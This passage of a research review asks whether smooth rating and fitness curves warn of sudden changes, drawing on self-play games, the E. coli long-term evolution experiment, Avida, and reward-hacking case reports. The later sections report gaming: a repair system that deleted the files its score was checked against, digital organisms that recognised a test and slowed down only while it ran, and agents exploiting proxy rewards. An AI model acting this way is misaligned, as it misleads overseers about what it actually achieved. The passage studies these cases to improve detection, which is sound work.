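Once a main exploiter had beaten the main agents in more than 70% of games, or had run out of time, the system saved a copy of it and reset the learner to the version trained to imitate humans. League exploiters had a one in four chance of a reset at the equivalent point. Each reset made the exploiter start again and search for a different weakness.

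On the published measures, AlphaStar's main agents improved steadily for all three races. The mix of units changed throughout, and the exploiters tried new armies much faster than the main agents did. The league therefore contained a good deal of abrupt change, but mostly in the exploiters, which were trained to specialise. The main agents encountered this change as a stream of new opponents.

At each point in training, Vinyals and colleagues also calculated the league's *Nash distribution*, the mixture of saved players that is hardest to exploit. Most of its weight was on recent players, which they take as a sign that the agents were not cycling through the same strategies. One saved player entered the mixture when it was created on day 20 but had dropped out by day 25, because newer agents beat it thoroughly.

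In a smaller experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, on one map with one race, agents trained by plain self-play forgot how to beat some of their past versions, with little effect on their Elo rating. They reached a rating of 1,519, and agents that also trained against past versions reached 1,540. That 21-point gap predicts that the stronger side wins about 53% of games. The methods differed much more in each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over the run, which was 46% for plain self-play and 71% for the mixed method.

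Each AlphaStar agent first learned to imitate human games, and the training rule then penalised choices that were very different from a human's. In the smaller experiment, an agent trained without any human data reached a rating of only 149, compared with 603 for the game's built-in "elite" computer opponent. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent which has learned to fight with ground units will at first do worse with aircraft, and is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of correct steps needed to use them well. Many of the changes in the league were therefore probably shifts towards strategies that the agents could already carry out to some degree, whereas the hide-and-seek agents had to find box-riding by chance.

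### Weaknesses that the league did not find

The main exploiters performed worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues read this as evidence that the main agents had become more robust, and they support it with the main agents' better results against a separate set of opponents that followed particular human strategies. In 2023, Huang, Wu and colleagues offered another explanation that also fits the exploiters' falling win rate, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. They rebuilt the AlphaStar league and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to find weaknesses, possibly because an exploiter searching freely from its starting point can no longer catch up with such strong opponents.

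Independent evidence supports the second explanation. Huang and colleagues point to games released by DeepMind in which human Grandmasters, players in the game's top league, easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the Cannon Rush, a kind of attack that DeepMind's January league had favoured and then abandoned. The January league and the 44-day league were separate runs, so these games don't show that the agents forgot the defence. But they suggest that when a strategy disappears from a league, the surviving agents may not be able to handle it and may only have stopped meeting it.

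In its official test, AlphaStar's final version played 30 games as each race on Blizzard's public server, under anonymous accounts, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues note that the test did not directly measure how easily someone could exploit the agent by playing it repeatedly. In a second DeepMind post, *AlphaStar* (October 2019), the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

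Huang and colleagues gave some of their exploiters a particular human strategy to pursue, because the space of strategies was too large to search without guidance. This made those exploiters better at finding flaws, and the main agent won 35 of 65 games against four leading professionals.

### A smaller league that settled on rushes

DeepMind describes how self-play can narrow an agent's repertoire. The agent practises the strategies that are easier to improve, and the ones it neglects then look even less effective. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at Tencent saw something like this in *TStarBot-X*, when they tried to reproduce AlphaStar with much less computing power. Their copy of the league produced games at about a seventieth of the original rate. The agents kept getting stronger, but in several repetitions the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, called Zergling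 Rush and Roach Push, and the league as a whole built only a few kinds of unit.

Measured strength rose in both the full-scale league and the small copy. The agents' strategies kept changing in the full-scale league but narrowed to a couple of rushes in the small copy. A developer who had only the strength curve could not have known which was happening. The narrowing recurred, so it looks like a result of the scale or the setup rather than of one seed.

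Han and colleagues then built TStarBot-X to restore the variety, mostly by hand. They trained separate models on human games that featured particular units or tactics, and started the exploiters from these models. They also wrote a few rules that nudged the main agent, for example towards building a certain structure after it had seen the opponent's aircraft. In week-long comparisons, the exploiters used many more kinds of unit and the main agents became stronger.

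The full TStarBot-X run lasted 57 days and produced 583 saved agents. Their ratings rose throughout, and noticeably faster after day 42. On that day, Han and colleagues switched on an extra training term that kept the main agent close to its own previous version during the first four minutes of each game. They credit this term with the faster improvement, and their shorter comparison runs support that explanation. But someone who saw only the rating curve might think the agents had discovered something new.

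### OpenAI Five's ten months

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five, in which each player controls a hero with its own abilities. OpenAI Five was trained in a single run from June 2018 to April 2019, which ended with a 2–0 win over the reigning world champions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports progress mainly as a curve of TrueSkill, a rating system similar in purpose to Elo. A random player scores zero, and a lead of about 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80% of games.

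The curve rises quickly at first, which Berner and colleagues think is because it is easier to learn to beat bad players consistently. It then climbs more gradually, with a visible bend about three-quarters of the way through the computing budget. They link the bend partly to two changes they made around that time. They gave the agent control of a new action, buyback, which returns a dead hero to the game in exchange for gold, and moved to a new version of Dota 2 with changed rules.

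The way the researchers drew the curve adds to the effect. They rated all the saved versions under the final rules of the game, including versions trained under older rules, so the early agents look worse than they were at the time. This problem is common in long projects, because ratings made under the rules in force at each date would not be comparable, while using one set of rules means testing some versions on rules they didn't train under.

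Buyback was one of more than twenty major changes the team made to the agent or the game during the ten months. To continue training after a change, they used a method they called *surgery*, which transferred the trained network into a new version that would at first play just as well. Any bend in the rating curve or shift in playing style near one of these changes therefore has at least two possible causes, the change itself and continued training.

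OpenAI Five's style of play changed during training. Early on, it concentrated on large team fights instead of accumulating resources. It won in under 20 minutes if it got ahead but had no way to recover if it fell behind. Later it gave more resources to its strongest heroes, as human teams do, and avoided fights when it was losing. The final agent moved heroes around the map more than people do and was more willing to attack with a badly injured hero when the risk was worth it.

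Berner and colleagues find the style difficult to analyse rigorously, and their account summarises what human players told them. It includes no dates, counts or measure of how quickly one habit replaced another. People also saw the agent only at occasional matches, so a gradual drift could have looked like a sudden change when they next played. Berner and colleagues add that the reward they designed, which included points for things such as collecting resources, probably influenced the style.

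After the championship, the team trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch under the final rules and without surgery. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing power, and Rerun eventually won over 98% of its games against the original. Berner and colleagues ran it to check the surgery method. It could also have tested whether the changes in style came in the same order when nobody intervened, but their account compares the two agents' strength and doesn't discuss style.

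OpenAI looked for hidden weaknesses by letting the public play against OpenAI Five. Over four days in April 2019, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games, so at least one team beat it more than once. This win rate is somewhat inflated, because the human teams abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games they lost. Excluding those games, human teams won about 1% of the time. Four days of play by amateurs might reveal an obvious flaw but could easily miss a subtle one.

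### The weakness in KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play and plays far above the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues searched systematically for its weaknesses by training a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo superhuman.

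Human amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. It wins against KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. Strong human players learned the attack and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help, and it also worked against other leading Go programs.

A rating computed from games against other strong programs could not reveal this flaw, because none of those opponents tried to build that position. The rating also doesn't show when the flaw appeared, and the attack gives little evidence about that. The flaw may have been there from early in training, in which case KataGo did not change abruptly.

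KataGo's weakness has also been hard to repair. Its developers trained it on positions from the attack, but Gleave's group found that the underlying weakness remained. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested three defences: training on positions constructed by hand, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none held up against a newly trained adversary, and most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. AlphaStar's exploiters were meant to provide this sort of protection during training, and the Go results suggest that patching one attack at a time may not remove the general fault.

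### How much a few runs can settle

These projects show that a rating can rise and strategy can change in the same run. AlphaStar is the clearest case, since DeepMind logged the agents' units as well as their ratings. A rising rating can also accompany a loss of variety, as in the Tencent copy, or conceal a serious flaw, as in KataGo. Hide-and-seek has the best record of separate strategies but is a weaker example of a smooth curve, because its main graph shows a reward that the two teams compete for.

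It would take many more runs to establish how often such changes occur and how regular their timing is. OpenAI plotted three seeds of hide-and-seek, and the full AlphaStar, TStarBot-X and OpenAI Five runs each happened essentially once. Even if box-riding appeared in all three hide-and-seek runs, that would be weak evidence that it nearly always does, because a strategy that appears in only 37% of runs would appear in all three about one time in twenty.

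The researchers also identified the stages in hindsight and picked statistics that suited the stages they had seen. Nobody wrote down beforehand what would count as a new strategy, or recorded how often the same statistics moved when nothing new was happening, so it is impossible to tell whether a rise in box movement would have been a useful warning or one of many false alarms. The projects that people write up at length are generally the ones that worked, so runs that stalled or settled on a rush strategy are probably underrepresented in the published record.

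Hide-and-seek would be the easiest of these experiments to improve on, because OpenAI released the environment's code. At the speed OpenAI reported, one run takes about four days to reach box-riding, and twenty seeds would take about eighty days on the same hardware. A team could settle its definitions and statistics before starting, keep the training rules unchanged throughout, and save the agents every hour.

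## Evolution experiments: bacteria and digital organisms

Biologists have run experiments with many copies of the same run, rules that stay fixed for years, and saved samples that the lab can restart, all of which the large self-play projects lacked. The best known is the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE), which Richard Lenski began in 1988 with the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. It has a smooth measure of progress, fitness, and it produced one striking innovation, so researchers can check how much fitness revealed about the innovation.

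### Twelve copies of one experiment

*What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski, 2017) describes the design. Six populations started from each of two strains that differ only by a neutral genetic marker. Each population lives in a flask with a little glucose. Every day a researcher moves 1% of the culture to fresh medium, where the cells multiply about 100-fold and run out of glucose. That is about 6.6 doublings a day, or roughly 2,400 generations a year. The bacteria do not exchange genes, so all variation comes from new mutations. The lab freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations, and the frozen cells can be revived later, much as a neural network can be restored from a checkpoint.

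To measure fitness, researchers thaw a sample and let it compete with a reference strain in the same medium. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, explain that the marker makes one competitor's colonies red and the other's white, so a researcher can count both before and after. Relative fitness, w, is the ratio of the two growth rates:

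w = ln(growth factor of the evolved strain) / ln(growth factor of the reference strain)

If the ancestor multiplies 30-fold and the evolved strain 170-fold, w is 5.14/3.40, or about 1.51.

Unlike the reward in self-play, this score can always refer to the same opponent. Like every rating, though, it assumes that results are transitive. Lenski and colleagues cite hundreds of contests among 21 samples from one LTEE population that showed no significant departure from transitivity. This doesn't hold for all microbes. Lenski mentions a yeast experiment by Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams in which each new type beat its predecessor while fitness declined over the long term, much like the self-play agents that cycle through strategies.

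### Forecasting the fitness curve

In 2013, Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two formulas to the average fitness of the populations over 50,000 generations, where t is the number of generations:

hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007 t / (t + 4431)

power law: w = (0.00515 t + 1)^0.0950

The hyperbola has a ceiling of about 1.70. The power law keeps rising ever more slowly, reaching about 1.70 at 50,000 generations and 2.25 after a million. In the range that Wiser and colleagues could observe, the curves are hard to tell apart by eye, differing by only 0.02 at 20,000 generations.

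The better test was to fit both formulas to only the first 20,000 generations and compare their predictions with later data. A chart on the LTEE project's website shows this comparison up to generation 50,000. The hyperbola consistently predicted too little improvement, while the power law was accurate.

Lenski and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 new competitions with samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. Because the gains were so small by this time, they replaced the ancestor with a much fitter reference strain. This let each competition run for three days, which made small differences easier to measure.

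| Generations | Hyperbola | Power law | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

Only the 50,000 to 60,000 interval lies beyond the data used to fit the formulas. The hyperbola clearly failed there, and the power law's prediction was also low, though that difference could be due to chance. Over the whole 20,000 generations, the power law's shortfall was marginally significant. The test covered only nine populations because the other three either no longer formed colonies that researchers could count reliably or had started to consume something other than glucose.

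Wiser and colleagues gave a possible explanation for the power law by showing that it follows from a model in which lineages with different beneficial mutations compete and each beneficial mutation helps less in a cell that is already fit. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) finds that a slowing fitness curve does little to distinguish between rival models, including some in which mutations do not interact. It is therefore possible to predict the curve well without knowing what produces it.

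The forecast also assumes that conditions stay the same. A follow-up experiment listed on the LTEE site varied the dilution of the bacteria at each transfer. With only a two-fold dilution, selection favoured qualitatively different traits, which violated a critical assumption of the model.

Fink and Manhart (2026) questioned the LTEE's fitness statistic, w, in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*. It is a ratio of log growth factors, which measures advantage per generation. One could equally take the difference between them, which measures advantage per daily cycle. In the example above, the evolved strain has w = 1.51 and a difference of 1.73. Suppose that in another contest the ancestor multiplies 20-fold and the evolved strain 100-fold. Then w is 1.54 and the difference is 1.61, so the two measures rank the two evolved strains in opposite orders.

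The choice of fitness measure can even affect the long-term trend. In a simulation by Fink and Manhart, a population gradually became less efficient at turning food into cells. This left less food for the ancestor in a shared flask, so the per-generation measure kept rising after the per-cycle measure had levelled off. A fitness curve that never levels off could therefore, in principle, result from the choice of measure. But when Fink and Manhart re-analysed the real LTEE contests, the long-term trend was the same on both measures. The ranking of the twelve populations differed between the measures at almost every time point, as did the fittest population overall. The re-analysis therefore supports the general trend but weakens claims about which population was ahead.

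### Steps under the smooth curve

The formulas describe an average. Lenski's slides for a talk at KITP, a physics institute in California, contrast this average with the fitness of a single population, which rises in steps over short periods. In the first 2,000 generations or so, beneficial mutations had large effects, and fitness jumped each time one of them spread through a population.

Researchers see these steps only if they sample often enough. A mutant that is 10% fitter than its neighbours needs about 130 generations, or 20 days, to go from 1% of the population to 99%. Samples taken 500 generations apart would usually miss the whole rise, and two sweeps between samples would look like one larger gain. Samples taken every 100 generations have a good chance of catching a sweep in progress and also show the flat stretches on either side. Averaging across populations also hides the steps,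 because a 10% step in one population raises the mean of twelve by less than 1%.

Cell size showed the same pattern as fitness. In 1996, Santiago Elena, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski reported that the average cell size in one population over its first 3,000 generations stayed level for long periods and then increased quickly. They attributed this to rare beneficial mutations sweeping through the population.

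Later steps are much harder to detect. The power law implies a gain of about 4% per 1,000 generations at generation 2,000 but only 0.3% at generation 31,500. A mutant with a 1% advantage also takes ten times as long to spread as one with a 10% advantage. The late curve looks smooth partly because each step is smaller than the error of a typical measurement.

Counting cells with a harmless mutation can reveal a sweep that fitness measurements do not. Aaron Novick and Leo Szilard did this in a continuously fed culture in the early 1950s. The number of these cells rose in a straight line, dropped abruptly, then began to rise again. Novick and Szilard inferred that a beneficial mutation had arisen in a cell without the harmless one, and that its descendants had displaced all the other cells, including the ones being counted. To check, they grew strains from before and after the drop in competition,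 and the later strain won. They could not tell from the count what the new mutation did.

### One population learns to use citrate

The LTEE medium also contains citrate, a chemical that binds metal ions. There are about twelve citrate molecules for every glucose molecule, so citrate is a large potential food source, but *E. coli* normally cannot use it when oxygen is present. The bacterium has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is not expressed in oxygen.

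Around generation 31,000, some cells in one population began to use citrate. The change surprised Lenski's group, according to National Geographic's *The Birth of the New, The Rewiring of the Old*. After generation 33,000 the citrate users became dominant, and the population grew several-fold. Zion, Katz and Hershberg (2024), in *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, write that it is still the only one of the twelve populations to have evolved this ability after more than 80,000 generations.

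Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, considered two explanations for the bacteria's new ability to grow on citrate. It might require an extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it might depend on earlier mutations, without which the last one would be useless or much less likely. They tested this by restarting evolution from samples frozen at different points. If the first explanation were right, bacteria restarted from the ancestor should be as likely to evolve the ability as those restarted from generation 30,000.

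*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones (strains that each descend from a single cell) from the first 15,000 generations. Across all the replays, 13 of the 270 clones produced a total of 17 citrate-using mutants, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. Even in these clones, the mutation remained extremely rare.

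Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, used the genomes of 29 clones to work out what had happened. They divide the innovation into three stages:

- *Potentiation*: earlier mutations made the ability reachable.
- *Actualisation*: a stretch of DNA was copied next to itself, which put a second copy of *citT* beside a genetic switch that is active in oxygen.
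- *Refinement*: further mutations made the weak new ability effective, at first by adding more copies of the rearranged stretch.

The population had split into several branches long before citrate use appeared, and three of them were still alive at that point. Blount and colleagues assigned most of the replay clones to a branch. In the branch that later produced the citrate users, 8 of 37 tested clones yielded mutants, compared with 2 of 55 and 2 of 97 in the other two. They infer at least two potentiating mutations, one before the branches separated and one in the successful branch.

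Potentiation could have worked by making the rearrangement more likely or by making its result more useful. To find out, Blount and colleagues put many copies of the rearranged DNA into the ancestor and into one clone from each branch. All four could then grow on citrate, but only the clone from the successful branch did so quickly and consistently. The mutants from the replays also favour the second explanation. All 19 examined had changes affecting *citT*, but of several kinds, including duplications with different boundaries and insertions of mobile DNA. The earlier mutations had therefore evidently not set up one particular rearrangement, though the team cannot rule out that they also made rearrangements more common.

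It is less certain what the potentiating mutations were. Erik Quandt and colleagues later studied *gltA*, the gene for an enzyme that makes citrate inside the cell. Kliebenstein (2015), in *Evolution retraces its steps to advance*, summarises their finding that one mutation removed a natural brake on the enzyme and that later ones made it less active, because the first had become harmful after other changes in the cell. He credits the first mutation with allowing weak growth on citrate, but in the 2012 analysis the *citT* duplication did that. The title of Quandt and colleagues' paper describes changes in the enzyme as potentiating and refining the innovation, which fits the 2012 account better.

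### What the fitness record could have revealed

Someone tracking only fitness would have had no warning. The potentiating mutations have no known effect that a researcher could screen for, and even the decisive mutation had little effect at first. When Blount and colleagues recreated it in a clone from shortly before the population's expansion, the bacteria did not start growing on citrate until more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out, and then grew only erratically. In the original experiment, they would have moved to a fresh flask after 24 hours. The recreated strain was only 1.0% fitter than its parent.

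That is about as much as the power law predicts for 3,000 generations of ordinary progress, and less than the typical difference between two LTEE populations. When the mutants made up 1% of the population, they would have raised its average fitness by 0.01%. Once citrate use became obvious, the standard fitness test stopped working, because the evolved cells could eat something that the reference strain couldn't. Lenski and colleagues left this population and two others out of their forecasting test, so the power law's success there doesn't show how well it predicts fitness after such an innovation.

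Blount's group later thawed older samples and found that a tiny fraction of cells from around generation 31,000 grew slowly on citrate. The population expanded shortly after generation 33,000. Trying to grow every frozen sample on citrate alone could therefore have revealed the new ability about 1,500 generations, or seven months, before it transformed the population. The experimenters would have had to choose citrate in advance. It was a plausible choice, because every flask contained it, but the test would have found nothing in the other eleven populations for decades.

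Genetic preparation for citrate use began much earlier. The successful branch had separated by generation 20,000, more than four years before the first citrate users appeared. But most clones from that branch produced no citrate users in the replays, so knowing that its members were better prepared would have been little help in predicting when, or whether, the change would come.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, say it was unclear why citrate use took so long to evolve and appeared only once. They argue that the population had to keep its potential to adapt until competition subsided. The fitness curve gives this limited support. Early on, a newcomer with a 1% advantage would probably have lost out to rivals with 10% advantages, but by generation 31,500 large improvements had become rare. The slowing of the smooth curve may therefore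 show when a weak new ability is more likely to survive, but not which ability will arise.

A forecaster at generation 20,000 could have predicted the average fitness at generation 50,000 quite accurately, but had no basis for predicting citrate use or when it would appear. More runs would only improve the estimate of how likely citrate use is to evolve. The twelve populations have so far evolved it once in about 900,000 combined generations. Even if the chance per generation had been constant, the 95% range estimated from one success would span a factor of about 200, and the replays show that the chance was not constant.

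### Avida: fifty runs of a harder problem

Computer simulations allow far more repeated runs and a complete record of ancestry. In the software platform Avida, short programs copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for processor time. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how a complicated ability arises from simpler ones.

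A program in Avida uses one unit of energy for each instruction it runs. It receives energy in proportion to its length, and gets more by reading in strings of 32 bits and outputting the result of a logical operation on them. The only logical instruction available is *nand*, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1, so programs have to build every other operation from it. The amount of extra energy depends on the smallest number of *nand* instructions that the operation requires.

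| *Nand* instructions needed | Operations | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT, NAND | 2 |
| 2 | AND, OR_N | 4 |
| 3 | OR, AND_N | 8 |
| 4 | NOR, XOR | 16 |
| 5 | EQU | 32 |

EQU, the hardest function, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. Rewards multiply, so a program that performs both NOT and AND gets eight times as much energy. A program can earn each reward only once in its lifetime.

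Each run began with 3,600 copies of an ancestral program that could reproduce but perform no logic, and lasted about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 runs. In another 50 runs, Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved, although these populations tried more different programs on average (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million). In a third set, they withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler operations, and 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU. The simpler operations mattered as a group, but no single one was essential. Lenski and colleagues answer the possible objection that rewarding useful intermediates biased the experiment by saying that evolutionary theory requires such intermediates.

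EQU appeared suddenly in the sense that, in 19 of the 23 successful runs, the first program that could perform it differed from its parent by a single mutation. But the rest of the program had to be in place already. In the run that the researchers traced in most detail, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. Twenty-two of those 35 instructions also served simpler operations.

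The detailed run also shows why a rising score can be a poor guide to progress. Of the 111 steps that led to EQU, 45 improved fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. One harmful mutation cut fitness by more than half because it destroyed the program's ability to do NAND, but a descendant acquired EQU in the next step. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared too, which showed that EQU depended on it. Only two individuals ever carried the damaged version, so the damage would have barely changed the population's average fitness. Five of the 23 runs had a harmful mutation immediately before the one that produced EQU, and in three of them EQU depended on the harmful mutation.

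Fitness in Avida rises in jumps, unlike the smooth curve of the LTEE, because the designers attached a large reward to each new operation. The runs are more useful for studying whether a population's existing abilities indicate what it will evolve next. The parents of the first EQU programs could already perform between four and eight of the simpler operations, with a median of seven. A high count may be a good precursor of EQU, but calculating its false-alarm rate would also require the counts from the 27 runs in which EQU never evolved. EQU took between 51 and 721 genetic steps to evolve, so its odds of evolving were much easier to estimate from these runs than its timing.

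The researchers had named and rewarded this ability in advance, unlike citrate use or the exploits that other digital organisms have found in their simulators. Detecting unexpected abilities would require a more general measure, such as *evolutionary activity statistics*, which track how long new components persist in a population.

### Repeated genes, different histories

The twelve bacterial populations have evolved similarly in some respects. Lenski reports that in populations with ordinary mutation rates, more than half of the mutations that altered proteins fell in 2% of the protein-coding genes. The exact same mutation almost never appeared in two populations, so the genes likely to change were much more predictable than the specific mutations in them.

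Some populations also diverged in ways that a typical fitness curve would not show. Half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates. In one population, two lineages have lived together for more than 40,000 generations, one better at using glucose and the other better at using acetate, a waste product that cells release into the medium.

Zion and colleagues' experiment suggests that mutations often depend on earlier ones. In 2015 they placed *E. coli* in five flasks of rich medium and have added no food since, so the survivors live on the remains of dead cells. They sequenced 637 clones from the first six years. Outside the lineages with unusually high mutation rates, about 88% of mutations fell in places that had changed in at least two of the five populations, though these places make up less than 6% of the genome. The populations also developed similar sets of lineages, each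 founded by a mutation in the cell's machinery for reading genes.

They then looked for pairs of sites in the genome where a mutation at one tended to accompany a mutation at the other. About a third of the sites that mutated repeatedly belonged to at least one such pair. In 294 of the 351 most reliable pairs, one mutation appeared first consistently enough to suggest that the other depended on it. If the same first mutations recur, each can serve as an early sign of the mutation that tends to follow, even though biologists often treat dependence on history as a reason evolution is unpredictable.

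This is a more systematic way to find precursors than reconstructing the history of one innovation, but the evidence is weaker. The pairs are associations across 18 lineages, and only about a fifth of them link genes with a known functional relationship. The mutations in a pair may occur together for other reasons, such as a shared response to conditions at that stage of the experiment. To establish that one mutation makes another possible or more likely to succeed, researchers would have to put the later mutation into bacteria with and without the earlier one for each pair, as Blount and colleagues did for citrate.

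## Case reports of simulator and reward exploits

Unlike the Avida programs that evolved EQU, digital organisms and trained agents sometimes score well in ways nobody intended. An *exploit* is a behaviour that gains score through a flaw in the simulator, the rules or the scoring, and *reward hacking* means earning a high reward through an exploit without doing the intended task. It is hard to get warning of an exploit from a smooth curve, because the curve plots the same score that the flaw inflates.

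### What the score did in known cases

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs, simulated creatures and robots. Most of them used a *fitness function*, a rule that scores each candidate so that the better ones leave more offspring. Some accounts describe how the score changed when an exploit appeared.

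GenProg repairs faulty software by breeding variants of it. In one experiment, it scored each variant by how closely the variant's output matched the correct output, which was stored in files. After several generations, many variants suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. One of them had deleted the files, and the scoring rule gave every variant a perfect score when there was nothing to compare with.

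In another case the score was high almost from the start, so the curve had no plateau and no later jump. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He thought the problem was hard enough to need many generations, so he grew suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared at once. They scored well because some very large forces overflowed the simulator's number format and counted as zero.

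Charles Ofria wanted to keep the replication speed of his digital organisms constant while he studied how they coped with harmful mutations, so his system tested each mutant in isolation and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level at first but later began to rise. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test, whose inputs never changed, and to stop replicating during it. Ofria then varied the inputs, but the rates kept rising, because some organisms now used their faster methods only part of the time and passed the test by chance. He noticed the problem because he knew the rates should have stayed constant; in an ordinary experiment, the rise would have looked like an improvement.

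In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train a network to play the Atari game Qbert. At each iteration, the algorithm made 798 slightly altered copies of the network, played one game with each, and moved the network towards the 50 that scored highest. After an hour of training, three runs had average scores of 5,850, 6,625 and 8,000. After five hours, the averages were 5,137, 16,673 and 263,242. In the highest-scoring run, the agent had found a previously unknown bug that let it keep collecting points after completing the first level.

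That average comes from 30 test games. In 22 of them the agent failed to trigger the bug and scored low, while in the other eight it scored up to nearly a million. During training, the researchers tested the current network on only two games per iteration. At a success rate of 8 in 30, both games would miss the bug about 54% of the time. The researchers also filtered noise out of the curves they published, which tends to flatten the isolated spikes that a half-learned exploit produces.

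Suspicious results can have causes other than exploits. For one logic problem, Babak Hodjat's system evolved a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. His team expected to find a bug in the scoring, but the solution passed every possible case. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm took five times as long as before to learn to reach a target. The slowdown was a sign that a change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The arm had learned to turn itself by whipping its elbow round.

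These accounts show what can happen but not how often. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody recorded how many runs produced no exploit, or how many produced one that went unnoticed. Lehman and colleagues believe that the most common source of surprise in the field is a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for, but this impression comes from people who had an anecdote to submit.

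### Why exploits arrive suddenly and look like progress

A search can select a behaviour only after some candidate has produced it. If one candidate in a million finds an exploit by chance, and the search tests 798 candidates per iteration, as in Qbert, the average wait is about 1,250 iterations. The exploit would appear within about 130 iterations in a tenth of runs, and take more than about 2,900 in another tenth. The score may not change during the wait, because a candidate that nearly triggers a bug often earns nothing extra.

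Once a candidate succeeds, selection can spread its exploit. In the Qbert algorithm, the best of the 798 copies contributes about 8% of the next update, four times the average share of the 50 copies used. The algorithm uses only the ranking, so a game worth a million points has no more influence than any other first place. The exploit must therefore keep turning up among the copies to spread. If it does, and if each update multiplies its odds by a similar factor, it will stay rare for a long time and then take over quickly. GenProg's deleted files are an exception because one variant raised every variant's score at once, without selection.

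An exploit looks like progress because it raises the score used to guide the search. Peter Krcah, who evolved simulated creatures to jump, first scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose, and some simply grew tall. He then scored the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some creatures appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as earlier ones, but they were toppling over in a way that swung this block into the air. Krcah discovered this by watching them, because the scores themselves were excellent. People also discovered box-riding in hide-and-seek by watching the games.

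Watching works for a few creatures but not for millions of attempts. The alternative is a separate measure that the exploit doesn't raise.

### Two rewards for the same agent

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, included such a measure in their experiments. They trained agents on a *proxy reward* and evaluated them on a *true reward* that represented what the designer wanted. They wrote nine flawed proxies across four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game). For each proxy, they trained networks of many sizes, the largest being 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

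As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of these, the fall was sharp and came with a change in behaviour, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In one task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars, which slowed the other traffic a little, while larger networks stopped the joining cars.

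A made-up example shows why holding a car on the ramp can raise a reward based on average speed. If a tenth car merges and all ten then travel at 24 metres per second, the average is 24. If it stays stopped on the ramp while the other nine travel at 28, the average across all ten is 25.2.

These sharp changes appear across networks of different sizes, not during a single training run. Pan and colleagues also varied training time for an agent in the Atari game, using a proxy reward that had not lowered the true reward as networks grew. Both rewards rose at first, but the true reward then fell as training continued, so a check early in training would not have revealed the problem.

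The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases Pan and colleagues measured, including some where hacking occurred. The correlation was weaker after training than during the first 1% of it, but still high. A designer who checked that the proxy usually agreed with the real goal would have had little reason to worry.

The count of five depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Its true reward fell because that reward included a political penalty for acting before the public could see a need. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would call it the better policy, so this is a less clear failure than the stopped cars.

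Pan and colleagues also tested whether detectors could spot the bad policies without seeing the true reward. Each detector measured how far a network's choices differed from those of a smaller network that people had checked. The best result was an 89% chance of rating a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing would give 50%. But each of the three detectors fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. The detectors also examined trained networks in which the change had already happened, so the test provides little evidence about whether they could give advance warning.

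### Dating the start of reward hacking

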